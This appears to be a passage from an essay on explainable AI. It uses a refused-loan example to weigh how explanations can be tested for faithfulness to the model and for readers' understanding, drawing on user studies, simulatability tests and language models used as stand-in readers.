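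Bohlender and Köhl leave verification to future research, and their wording makes it difficult in two ways. They require that *any* representative member of the group understand, which testing a sample can't prove. If 30 applicants read the letter and all understood it, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. And if one of them didn't understand it, the supplier could reply that this person wasn't representative, so a supplier who is allowed to make that objection after the test can never fail it.

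The bank can solve both problems by defining the group in advance and replacing "any" with a percentage. For example, it could show refused applicants who read English four altered versions of their application, and require that at least 80% of them can use the letter to pick the one the bank would approve. If 45 out of 50 succeed, the supplier has probably met the requirement, because if the letter worked for only 80% of readers, at least 45 would succeed less than 5% of the time.

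So the bank can verify a requirement that refers to an audience, but only after replacing "understanding" with a narrower task. The bank must also choose the percentage, and the remaining 20% may be the people with the least experience of credit. If the bank later changes the model or starts lending to a different group, the old result may no longer apply.

### Mechanism and meaning

The alternative is to write two requirements. In the report for the US standards institute NIST that applied fuzzy-trace theory to AI, Broniatowski argues that explainability and interpretability are distinct. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output and is justified by how the system works. An interpretation tells someone what the output means for their decision and is justified by the system's purpose. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the software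 detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

In a longer example, an algorithm recommends rejecting someone who wants to rent a home. The explanation is that the landlord's system uses a logistic regression with certain coefficients, and that the applicant's details give a probability of success below the threshold. This explanation need not single out any fact about the applicant, although an analyst might notice that rental history made the largest contribution. The interpretation is that the applicant looks like a risk because they have no rental history. Broniatowski considers this more useful to the applicant, who can respond by building up a history. The applicant can understand it without knowing any machine learning, as long as they know why landlords care about past rentals.

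The example also shows that the second requirement depends on the first. The interpretation is right only if rental history was the main factor, and the landlord needs the explanation to know that. If the main factor had been low income, the advice to build up a rental history would be wrong but sound just as sensible. The advice is also less practical than it seems, since people usually get a rental history by renting. An interpretation tied to a system's purpose can make the rule look reasonable when the applicant's best response might be to challenge it.

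Broniatowski's terms are nearly the reverse of Rudin's. For Rudin, the loan formula is interpretable because a person can follow the computation. Broniatowski would call it a "white-box" model, which is good for explanation, but would say it has no interpretation until somebody relates the result to the reader's goals. If a contract required an "interpretable" system, Rudin would take that to mean a readable formula, while Broniatowski would take it to mean a meaningful message.

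#### Moving between how and why

Broniatowski supports the distinction with an idea from engineering. Jens Rasmussen, who studied how technical experts dealt with complex systems such as nuclear power plants, described such systems at several levels, from their purpose down to their physical parts. Broniatowski applies this "abstraction hierarchy" to a system that recommends loans:

| Level | In the loan system |
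|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Recommend loans |
| Abstract function | Determine a credit score |
| General function | Run a deep neural network |
| Physical function | Carry out computations |
| Physical form | Workstation and data storage |

Asking how the system does something leads down a level, and asking why leads up. For example, the system recommends loans by determining a credit score, and it runs a neural network to determine that score. Explanations belong towards the bottom and interpretations towards the top. MYCIN's users moved through its reasoning in a similar way with the commands WHY and HOW.

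The hierarchy works better for a whole system than for one decision. A refused applicant who asks why and moves to the top of the hierarchy learns that the bank lends to people who are likely to repay. That is true, but it applies equally to everyone the bank refuses. The 90% credit use and the short history distinguish this applicant, and the bank can learn how much they mattered only by examining how the model calculates the score. The most useful answer therefore combines a fact about the mechanism with a purpose the reader cares about.

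The hierarchy also has five levels, not two. Broniatowski writes that designing an explainable or interpretable system comes down to choosing the right level of abstraction for each user, and that the division between developers and everyone else is not absolute. This sounds more like one requirement with an adjustable level of detail. The best argument for keeping two requirements is the practical one that a company can assign them to different teams and measure them separately, just as it can require 85% accuracy without specifying an algorithm.

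The psychological evidence is also indirect. Broniatowski relies mostly on research into how people understand numbers and text, and cites only preliminary data for the claim that people work out what a model's output means separately from describing how it was produced. The division of readers is debatable too. Broniatowski expects regulators to benefit more from interpretations, but the court-appointed expert in the Vienna dispute over a refused phone contract wanted the mathematical formula.

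### Checking the system instead of explaining it

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with about 50 contributors, separates the two aims more sharply and adds a third. Under "Model-Centered Interpretability", developers would keep using tools such as LIME and SHAP to study and debug models, but nobody would present the results to the public as reasons for a decision. "User-Sensible AI" would adapt to particular groups, usually through a professional who passes on the system's results in terms that suit the group. The third aim is verification, in which experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes and then certify it. Patients take medicines without knowing how they work because they trust their doctor and pharmacist, and the contributors want people to be able to rely on AI in the same way.

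One of their examples is a good argument for separate requirements. A model chose scanning protocols in neuroradiology, and a feature-attribution method was used to highlight the words in the text that influenced its choices. The method passed a deletion test because the model performed much worse without the highlighted words. But experts found that the highlighting often missed the clinically decisive words. The model may have ignored important evidence, or the highlighting may have been incomplete. A single explainability score would have hidden the conflict between the two results.

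The contributors also consider whether experts could verify explanations as well as outputs. They reply that if an explanation misdescribes the model, an expert's approval turns it into "expert-endorsed misinformation". This warning is fair for doctors who check only whether an explanation makes medical sense, but it doesn't apply to an expert who can rerun the model to test whether the stated reason affects the result.

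They also argue that explaining a black box with a second model is self-defeating. If the second model matches the first completely, the black box is unnecessary, as Rudin argued. If it doesn't, the relationship between the two is opaque and needs a third model to explain it, then a fourth, and so on. The second half of this argument is weak. A street map leaves out most of a city, but people can check its accuracy by looking at the streets, without another map. A bank can likewise compare its two models directly, without building a third.

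Some decisions are easier to verify than others. A later test can often confirm or refute a diagnosis, but a bank doesn't normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. Refused applicants also learn from certification only that the system works well in general, when they wanted to know what had counted against them. In Europe, many of them have a right to an answer, which the Court of Justice recognised in the Vienna case.

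Even when explainability as a property of the model is separated from understanding in the user, the model property still depends on the audience. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* defines an interpretable model as one that developers and domain experts can directly understand, and treats a model's opacity as relative to who is looking at it. A bank that adopted this definition would still have to specify which developers and experts it meant.

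### What to explain and how to tell it

Designers can also separate the content of an explanation from its presentation. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, wanted to explain to online shoppers why an AI system had labelled a product review fake. They first interviewed ten people about how they spot fakes. The interviewees looked for cues such as detail from real experience, a coherent story and believable emotion. The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review and used the cues to explain the result. ChatGPT then rewrote the explanation for shoppers in a hurry, working only from the earlier explanation and not from the review.

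The researchers compared these explanations with a common alternative that highlights influential words. For six reviews, 166 people saw both kinds and rated which was better, from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). The averages were 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for needing less mental effort. These are large differences, but participants seem mostly to have been reporting a general preference rather than judging six separate qualities, since satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99. ChatGPT had also classified every review correctly, so the study couldn't show whether its explanations would help people notice a mistake.

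Naveed and colleagues write that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a result, and that their instructions do not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. But their understandability measure included the statement that the explanation made the AI's decision-making process more transparent. Participants preferred the written explanations on that measure too, and in their comments many treated the explanations as accounts of how the AI had reached its decision, which the researchers had not designed them to be.

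This may do little harm to a shopper, who can read the review and look for any contradictions the explanation mentions. It matters much more to someone whose genuine review a website has removed, because they need to know what led the system to flag it.

For loans, the method could fail badly. If the bank interviewed applicants about why banks refuse people, many would probably mention low income. A language model instructed to explain refusals in those terms might then blame income, which the formula doesn't use. The bank could keep the separation but limit the letter to reasons drawn from the formula, and use interviews with applicants to help choose among those reasons and word them clearly.

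### What each approach gives up

A single requirement makes it harder for the bank to locate a fault. If too few applicants pass the test, the letter may be confusing, or it may be clear but wrong about the model. The bank also has to recruit readers to run the test, whereas software could check every letter against the model. A bank that updates its model every month would probably skip most of the reader tests.

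If explainability is two separate requirements, the bank can meet both even when its letter no longer matches its model. Suppose it changes the weight on credit use from −2.0 to −2.5 and updates the technical documentation, but forgets to update the letter. The documentation meets the first requirement because it describes the new model correctly, and the letter meets the second because applicants still find it clear and meaningful. But credit use of 27% now gives the refused applicant a probability of only 0.67, and they would have to reduce it to 22% for approval.

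With this mistake, the system would not be explainable under Bohlender and Köhl's definition, because an applicant who believes 27% is enough doesn't understand what would lead to approval. But the bank would notice the mistake only if it compared applicants' answers with the new model's decisions. If the bank prefers two requirements, it also needs to require every reason and number in a letter to come from the version of the model that made the decision.

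## How can an explanation be tested against both the model and the reader?

A bank that had sent out an outdated letter could discover the mistake by asking readers to predict the model's decision about another applicant, then running the model on that applicant. This tests the letter and its readers together, so a wrong prediction may mean that the letter is false, or that it is true and the reader drew the wrong conclusion.

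### A true reason and a false belief

The refused applicant has two years of credit history, uses 90% of the limit and has never missed a payment. Suppose the bank writes only that the applicant's credit history was too short. This is true, since about eight and a quarter years of history would have led to approval. The bank then asks people who have read the letter to predict its decision for two others:

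| New applicant | The model's decision | What a reader would expect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years of history, 90% of limit used, none missed | Approval (probability 0.73) | Approval |
| 2 years of history, 25% of limit used, none missed | Approval (probability 0.71) | Refusal |

The second prediction is wrong. A reader who learns that two years was too short for one person will assume it is too short for everyone. A validator who checked the letter against the formula would find nothing false in the letter, yet an applicant who believed it might wait six years for a loan instead of paying down a credit card.

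The bank could add that cutting credit use to 27% would also have been enough. Readers would then probably predict the decisions for both applicants correctly. But they might still expect a refusal for someone with five years of history who uses half the limit, and the bank would approve that person too (0.73). The result of the test therefore depends on which applicants the bank asks about.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

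Tests like this measure simulatability. The bank's two questions are a form of counterfactual simulation, because readers know one decision and predict what the model will do after a single input changes. In forward simulation, readers make predictions for new inputs instead of altered ones. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a 2026 paper, uses counterfactual simulation to test explanations of language models.

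People can often guess a model's output without help, so researchers subtract what they could do anyway:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose that without the letter about short history, 50% of readers correctly predict the model's decision for the applicant with nine years of history, and 70% do for the applicant using 25% of the limit. With the letter, the figures are 95% and 10%. Average accuracy falls by 7.5 percentage points, from 60% to 52.5%. If the bank had asked only about the first applicant, it would have reported a gain of 45 points. The bank should also ask about applicants the model refuses, since a reader who always answered "approve" would get both of these questions right.

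Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured the gain from five kinds of explanation. They tested 32 undergraduates with at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions about two tasks. In one, a model judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive. In the other, it used a table of personal facts to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

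In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. The new cases came without explanations because an explanation can give away the answer, as when LIME shows an estimate of the model's output. Hase and Bansal also used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so students couldn't succeed by working out the true answer and assuming the model was right.

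The gains, in percentage points, were mostly small. The first two columns and the last two divide up the same responses in different ways:

| Explanation | Table data | Film reviews | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights for a few features) | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that usually gives the same output) | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (a similar known case) | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
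| Decision boundary (edits that change the output) | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two gains were statistically significant. LIME's gain on tabular data had a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points, and the prototypes' gain in counterfactual tests had one of about 1 to 18 points. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result. The intervals were also wide, so the other methods may have had useful effects that the tests did not detect.

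Students rated the combined explanations among the best, although these explanations did not clearly help them predict. In the counterfactual tests, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated an explanation higher. For film reviews, they estimated that moving from a rating of 4 to 5 changed accuracy by between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

One failure resembles the letter about short history. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition. The researchers then changed several words, including "bittersweet", and the output became negative. The rule covered only sentences that contained "bittersweet", so readers couldn't use it to predict the output without that word. After seeing explanations of various kinds, 7 of 13 students predicted the change correctly.

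### Knowing where the model looked

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested six ways of making saliency maps. They assigned different people to each type of explanation because, they argue, people who take the same test twice may improve through practice. They recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed their checks.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. One group had no maps, and the others saw maps only while studying. One of those groups had maps that marked visually striking areas without using the model, to check whether any map would make people pay more attention.

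Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group without maps and combined the results of the three rounds. A score above 1 means that the maps helped:

| Task | Maps made without the model | Six real methods |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 0.95 | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Leaves from two plant families | 1.02 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 0.94 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

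The model for huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and a map could show this clearly. By the last round, people who had studied maps from the best method, Grad-CAM, predicted 84% of the model's outputs correctly, compared with 63% for people without maps. The leaf maps helped a little. The fox maps did not help, although the model often confused the two species and an engineer would want to know why.

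Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps showed which parts of an image the model used but not what it detected there. A map can highlight a fox's ear without showing whether the model responded to its shape, size or colour. Similarly, a bank could tell an applicant that credit use mattered without saying how much would have been acceptable. The researchers found that maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two categories looked more alike. This supports their explanation, but the study had only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

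They also checked whether more faithful maps were more useful. A method's score on a deletion test did not predict how much it helped people, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. Deletion tests measure faithfulness imperfectly, so this doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant. But a developer who chose a method by its deletion score alone could easily have picked one that taught people less.

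### What a good score can hide

Pinto and Paquette argue that simulation tests measure faithfulness and intelligibility together, because people can't predict a model's output well unless the explanation is accurate and they understand it. They add that if the model is simple enough, people may succeed without knowing what the model is for. In their own test, participants compared grids of features labelled v01 to v24 to predict whether a model would accuse a student of "gaming the system". Someone could match the patterns correctly without knowing what any of the labels meant.

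A reader can also predict well from an unfaithful explanation, as in the earlier example of a bank that refuses everyone from one district but blames high credit use. A tester therefore needs cases where the stated reason and other possible reasons lead to different decisions, and needs access to the model to find them.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the explanation might be wrong or the reader might have misunderstood it. The bank can check the letter about short history by running the model with a longer history. This confirms that the letter is true, so the bank then has to find out why people misread it.

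### Predicting what readers will infer

If researchers could predict how people interpret explanations, they could catch some misunderstandings before running a study. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) presents a theory of how people interpret saliency maps. The researchers propose that people first expect an AI to classify a picture as they would themselves. When people see a map, they compare it with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their expectation towards the answer whose map matches best.

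The theory is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the picture, e is the map, and c is an answer the AI might have given. P(c | x) is how likely the reader thinks that answer is before seeing the map, and P(c | e, x) is how likely they think it is afterwards. The sum runs over all the possible answers. The remaining term measures how well the map fits an answer:

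p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

The similarity is between the AI's map and the map people would draw for answer c. The number λ sets how quickly a poor match counts against an answer.

For example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI labelled a picture "toaster" and a 30% chance that it chose "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to what people would highlight for a toaster and 0.8 to what they would highlight for a quill. If λ is 5, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" over "toaster" by e^(5 × 0.5), or about 12, which raises the reader's belief in "quill" from 30% to 84%.

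Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 pictures, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. They asked 41 people to predict the AI's answers without maps and 46 others to do so with maps. Separate groups marked the areas they thought important for each answer. Without maps, people expected the AI to choose the correct label 73% of the time. People with maps were about 14 points better at predicting the AI's answer when it was wrong, and slightly worse when it was right. On 33 of the 89 pictures, people predicted less accurately with the map.

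Across pictures, the theory's predictions of how often people would be right had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual results. This analysis was unplanned. The theory also started from people's measured guesses without maps, so some of the agreement may come from those guesses. But a version that ignored the maps predicted people's answers significantly less well, which suggests that the comparison between maps captures something about how people read them.

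The calculation predicts what a reader will believe without using the AI's actual answer. A designer could use it to find and remove misleading maps, but a dishonest one could use it to select them. The calculation requires people to draw maps for every picture, and applying it to a loan letter would also require a measure of how similar two written reasons are.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) argues that the causes in the model should match the kind of reasoning that people take the explanation to describe. Suppose one part of a system selects words from a review and another part classifies the review from those words alone. Highlighting the words is faithful in one sense, because the second part received nothing else. But the first part could have already classified the review and selected words that signal the result, even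 if they are meaningless to a person. Readers would then wrongly take the words as evidence for the classification.

Developers can also use human performance to choose a model. Lage and colleagues did this in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018). They found several models that predicted well, timed people working out the models' outputs, and used the results to choose which model to test next. The kind of simplicity that seemed to suit people best varied with the data, so a fixed rule such as "prefer the smaller model" may not always work. A bank with two equally accurate models could choose the one whose outputs its loan officers can work out more easily, though it should check how accurately they do this as well as how quickly.

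### Finding the step that failed

Developers can't learn what to fix from a single score for prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim divided evaluations into three levels by who takes part. In the most realistic tests, the system's intended users do their real tasks. Simpler tests use anyone willing to do a simplified task, and the cheapest use only mathematical measures. Tests at the lower levels cost less, but developers learn less from them about whether the explanation will help in practice.

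Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, instead divide evaluations by what they measure. An explanation gives people information, the information should help them understand the system, and understanding should help them achieve something. A bank could test its letter at each stage:

| Stage | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
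| Information | Is the stated reason true? | Run the model with a longer history |
| Understanding | What do readers now believe about the bank's decisions? | Ask about the two new applicants |
| Outcome | Do applicants make changes that get them a loan? | Follow their later applications |

The letter about short history passes the first stage but fails the second. A bank that looked only at outcomes might not see the problem for six years, and even then couldn't be sure of the cause. Speith and Langer also warn that an outcome such as trust can improve without users understanding more, because an explanation may only make a decision look justified. When they sorted published methods by stage, they found none that measured outcomes without human participants.

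Failures can also overlap. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, divide them into those specific to the system and those specific to the user. Applied to a bank, the types might look like this:

| Source | Type of failure | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Misleading | The letter blames income, which the formula doesn't use |
| System | Contradictory | Two methods rank the applicant's credit history differently |
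| User | Mismatched | The applicant wants to know what to change and receives a list of weights |
| User | Counterintuitive | A loan officer rejects a true explanation because it leaves out income |
| User | Biased inference | A reader treats the first of several reasons as the only important one |

Bove and colleagues recommend testing faithfulness first, since developers can do this without recruiting anyone and need the result to interpret later tests. They also point out that some failures come from a poor fit between the parts of the process. The letter about short history seems to be one of these, because the reason is true and its readers are interpreting it as people normally interpret a single reason. Calling this a user failure would hold the applicant responsible for a problem the bank can fix by rewriting the letter.

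Explanations need to be tested for both faithfulness and readers' reactions because improving one does not always improve the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports several examples. In one, a system explained why a language model was uncertain about a claim when pieces of evidence agreed or conflicted. The version that followed the agreements and conflicts in the model's input more closely scored higher for faithfulness, but people found the other version more helpful.

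Both versions were more faithful than ordinary prompting, and people generally preferred them, so the two qualities can also improve together. In another study, Sun and colleagues trained language models to score better on tests of whether their written reasoning was faithful. Some models' reasoning became visibly more consistent with their answers, while others' changed little on the surface. They conclude that plausibility and measured faithfulness need not improve together. This conclusion rests on a manual check of examples rather than a test of readers. It also depends on the measure of faithfulness, since improvement on one measure often did not carry over to others.

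How much each quality matters also depends on what the explanation is used for. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao and colleagues surveyed XAI experts and online workers. They argue that researchers should choose evaluation criteria to suit what people want to do with an explanation.

Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard set of tests. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) note that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance. They examined 274 healthcare papers at the last stage of selection and kept 82. They rejected 84 for having no user study and 39 for not evaluating the explanation itself. Even researchers who recruit users for a medical AI system do not always measure what the explanation contributed.

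### Language models as readers

Tests with people can be fairly cheap. Colin and colleagues estimate that evaluating one method on one of their tasks with online workers costs about $50. Tests with doctors or loan officers cost far more, so some researchers use language models as stand-in readers. They give a language model an explanation of another system and measure how well the language model predicts that system's outputs.

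In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help people and language models predict its answers. They used yes-or-no questions that required some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Readers saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models.

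The size of the gain depended on the reader. Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15, partly because the stronger model predicted better without them. So developers who report a gain need to say which reader they tested. On one set of questions, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Hong and Roth also recorded how often the models made a guess at all, so some of the gain may have come from explanations making the models more willing to answer.

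#### Predicting without the explanation

A more basic problem is that a language model may be able to predict the answer without an explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of systems that sort texts into categories, such as a person's profession. The systems had misclassified half the test cases, so always choosing the correct category would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when given only the task and the names of the categories.

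To score 70%, a reader who predicted the system's answer in every case it got right would also have to predict its answer in 40% of the cases it got wrong. The language models may make the same mistakes as the system because some texts are ambiguous or because they learned similar associations. Balancing the cases, as Hase and Bansal did for people, does not remove this advantage.

Explanations usually made only a small difference. In one test, the language models had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One explanation linked dentists to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave academic terms such as "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against that category. The average score was 71.2% with either explanation. Three of the four models did slightly better with explanations overall, and the fourth did worse. Explanations made more difference when the categories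 were hard to distinguish, such as anger and annoyance.

Researchers have tried to stop language models from using what they know by replacing the names of categories with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. An "explanation" that only revealed which category each label stood for scored higher than all the real explanations they compared it with, although it contained nothing about how the system worked. They recommend including such an explanation as a check, and testing more cases that the system gets wrong.

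Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, found a similar problem with predictions about diabetes, credit and reoffending. They measured how often an explanation correctly implied which way the output would move when the input changed, so guessing would score 0.5. A language model that wrote explanations without access to the system scored 0.74. Their own method, which checked its explanations against the system, scored 0.70.

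They then removed the most important input from each system and retrained it. On the reoffending data, the score of the language model without access fell from 0.78 to 0.54, because what it knew about reoffending no longer matched what the system did. The average score of the method that checked the system stayed about the same, at 0.71. A bank could similarly include cases where its model behaves oddly, such as the customer with 30 years of history who gets a loan despite missing six payments. A reader who relied on general knowledge of lending would expect a refusal.

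Kim and colleagues' method tests the claims in a draft explanation. If the draft attributes a decision to one feature, the software changes that feature and runs the system again. It then removes or rewrites any claim that fails. In a computer game where general knowledge was less useful, the behaviour implied by the resulting explanations had an accuracy of 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative and 0.18 when the language model reconsidered its draft without these tests.

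This method tests an explanation more thoroughly against the model than against a reader. A language model chose the test cases and worked out what each explanation implied, and Kim and colleagues did not check whether people would draw the same conclusions. Different explanations were also scored on different test cases in the game, so an explanation that made simple claims could get easier ones.

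#### Whether they read as people do

A language model that predicts as accurately as people on average may still make different mistakes. It might use information about credit scoring to infer that the letter about short credit history leaves something out, while an applicant takes the letter as the full explanation. Researchers therefore have to compare individual answers as well as average accuracy.

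*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an experiment in which different language models simulated survey participants. Given the same instructions, the models produced significantly different patterns of answers. Only one model's answers matched the expectation that the wording of a choice would influence economists less than other people. This is another reason to be cautious about simulated readers, since a developer could get a different result by changing the model that simulates the reader.

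*UnexpectedParrots* proposes a more limited use: testing a questionnaire on 50 simulated people before giving it to real ones. Researchers read the simulated participants' reasoning to see whether they understood each question as intended. A bank could test drafts of its letter the same way. If several simulated readers conclude that two years of history is always too short, the bank can rewrite the letter before an applicant sees it. If all the simulated readers predict correctly, the bank still needs to ask some applicants, because the language models may have supplied information that the letter left out.
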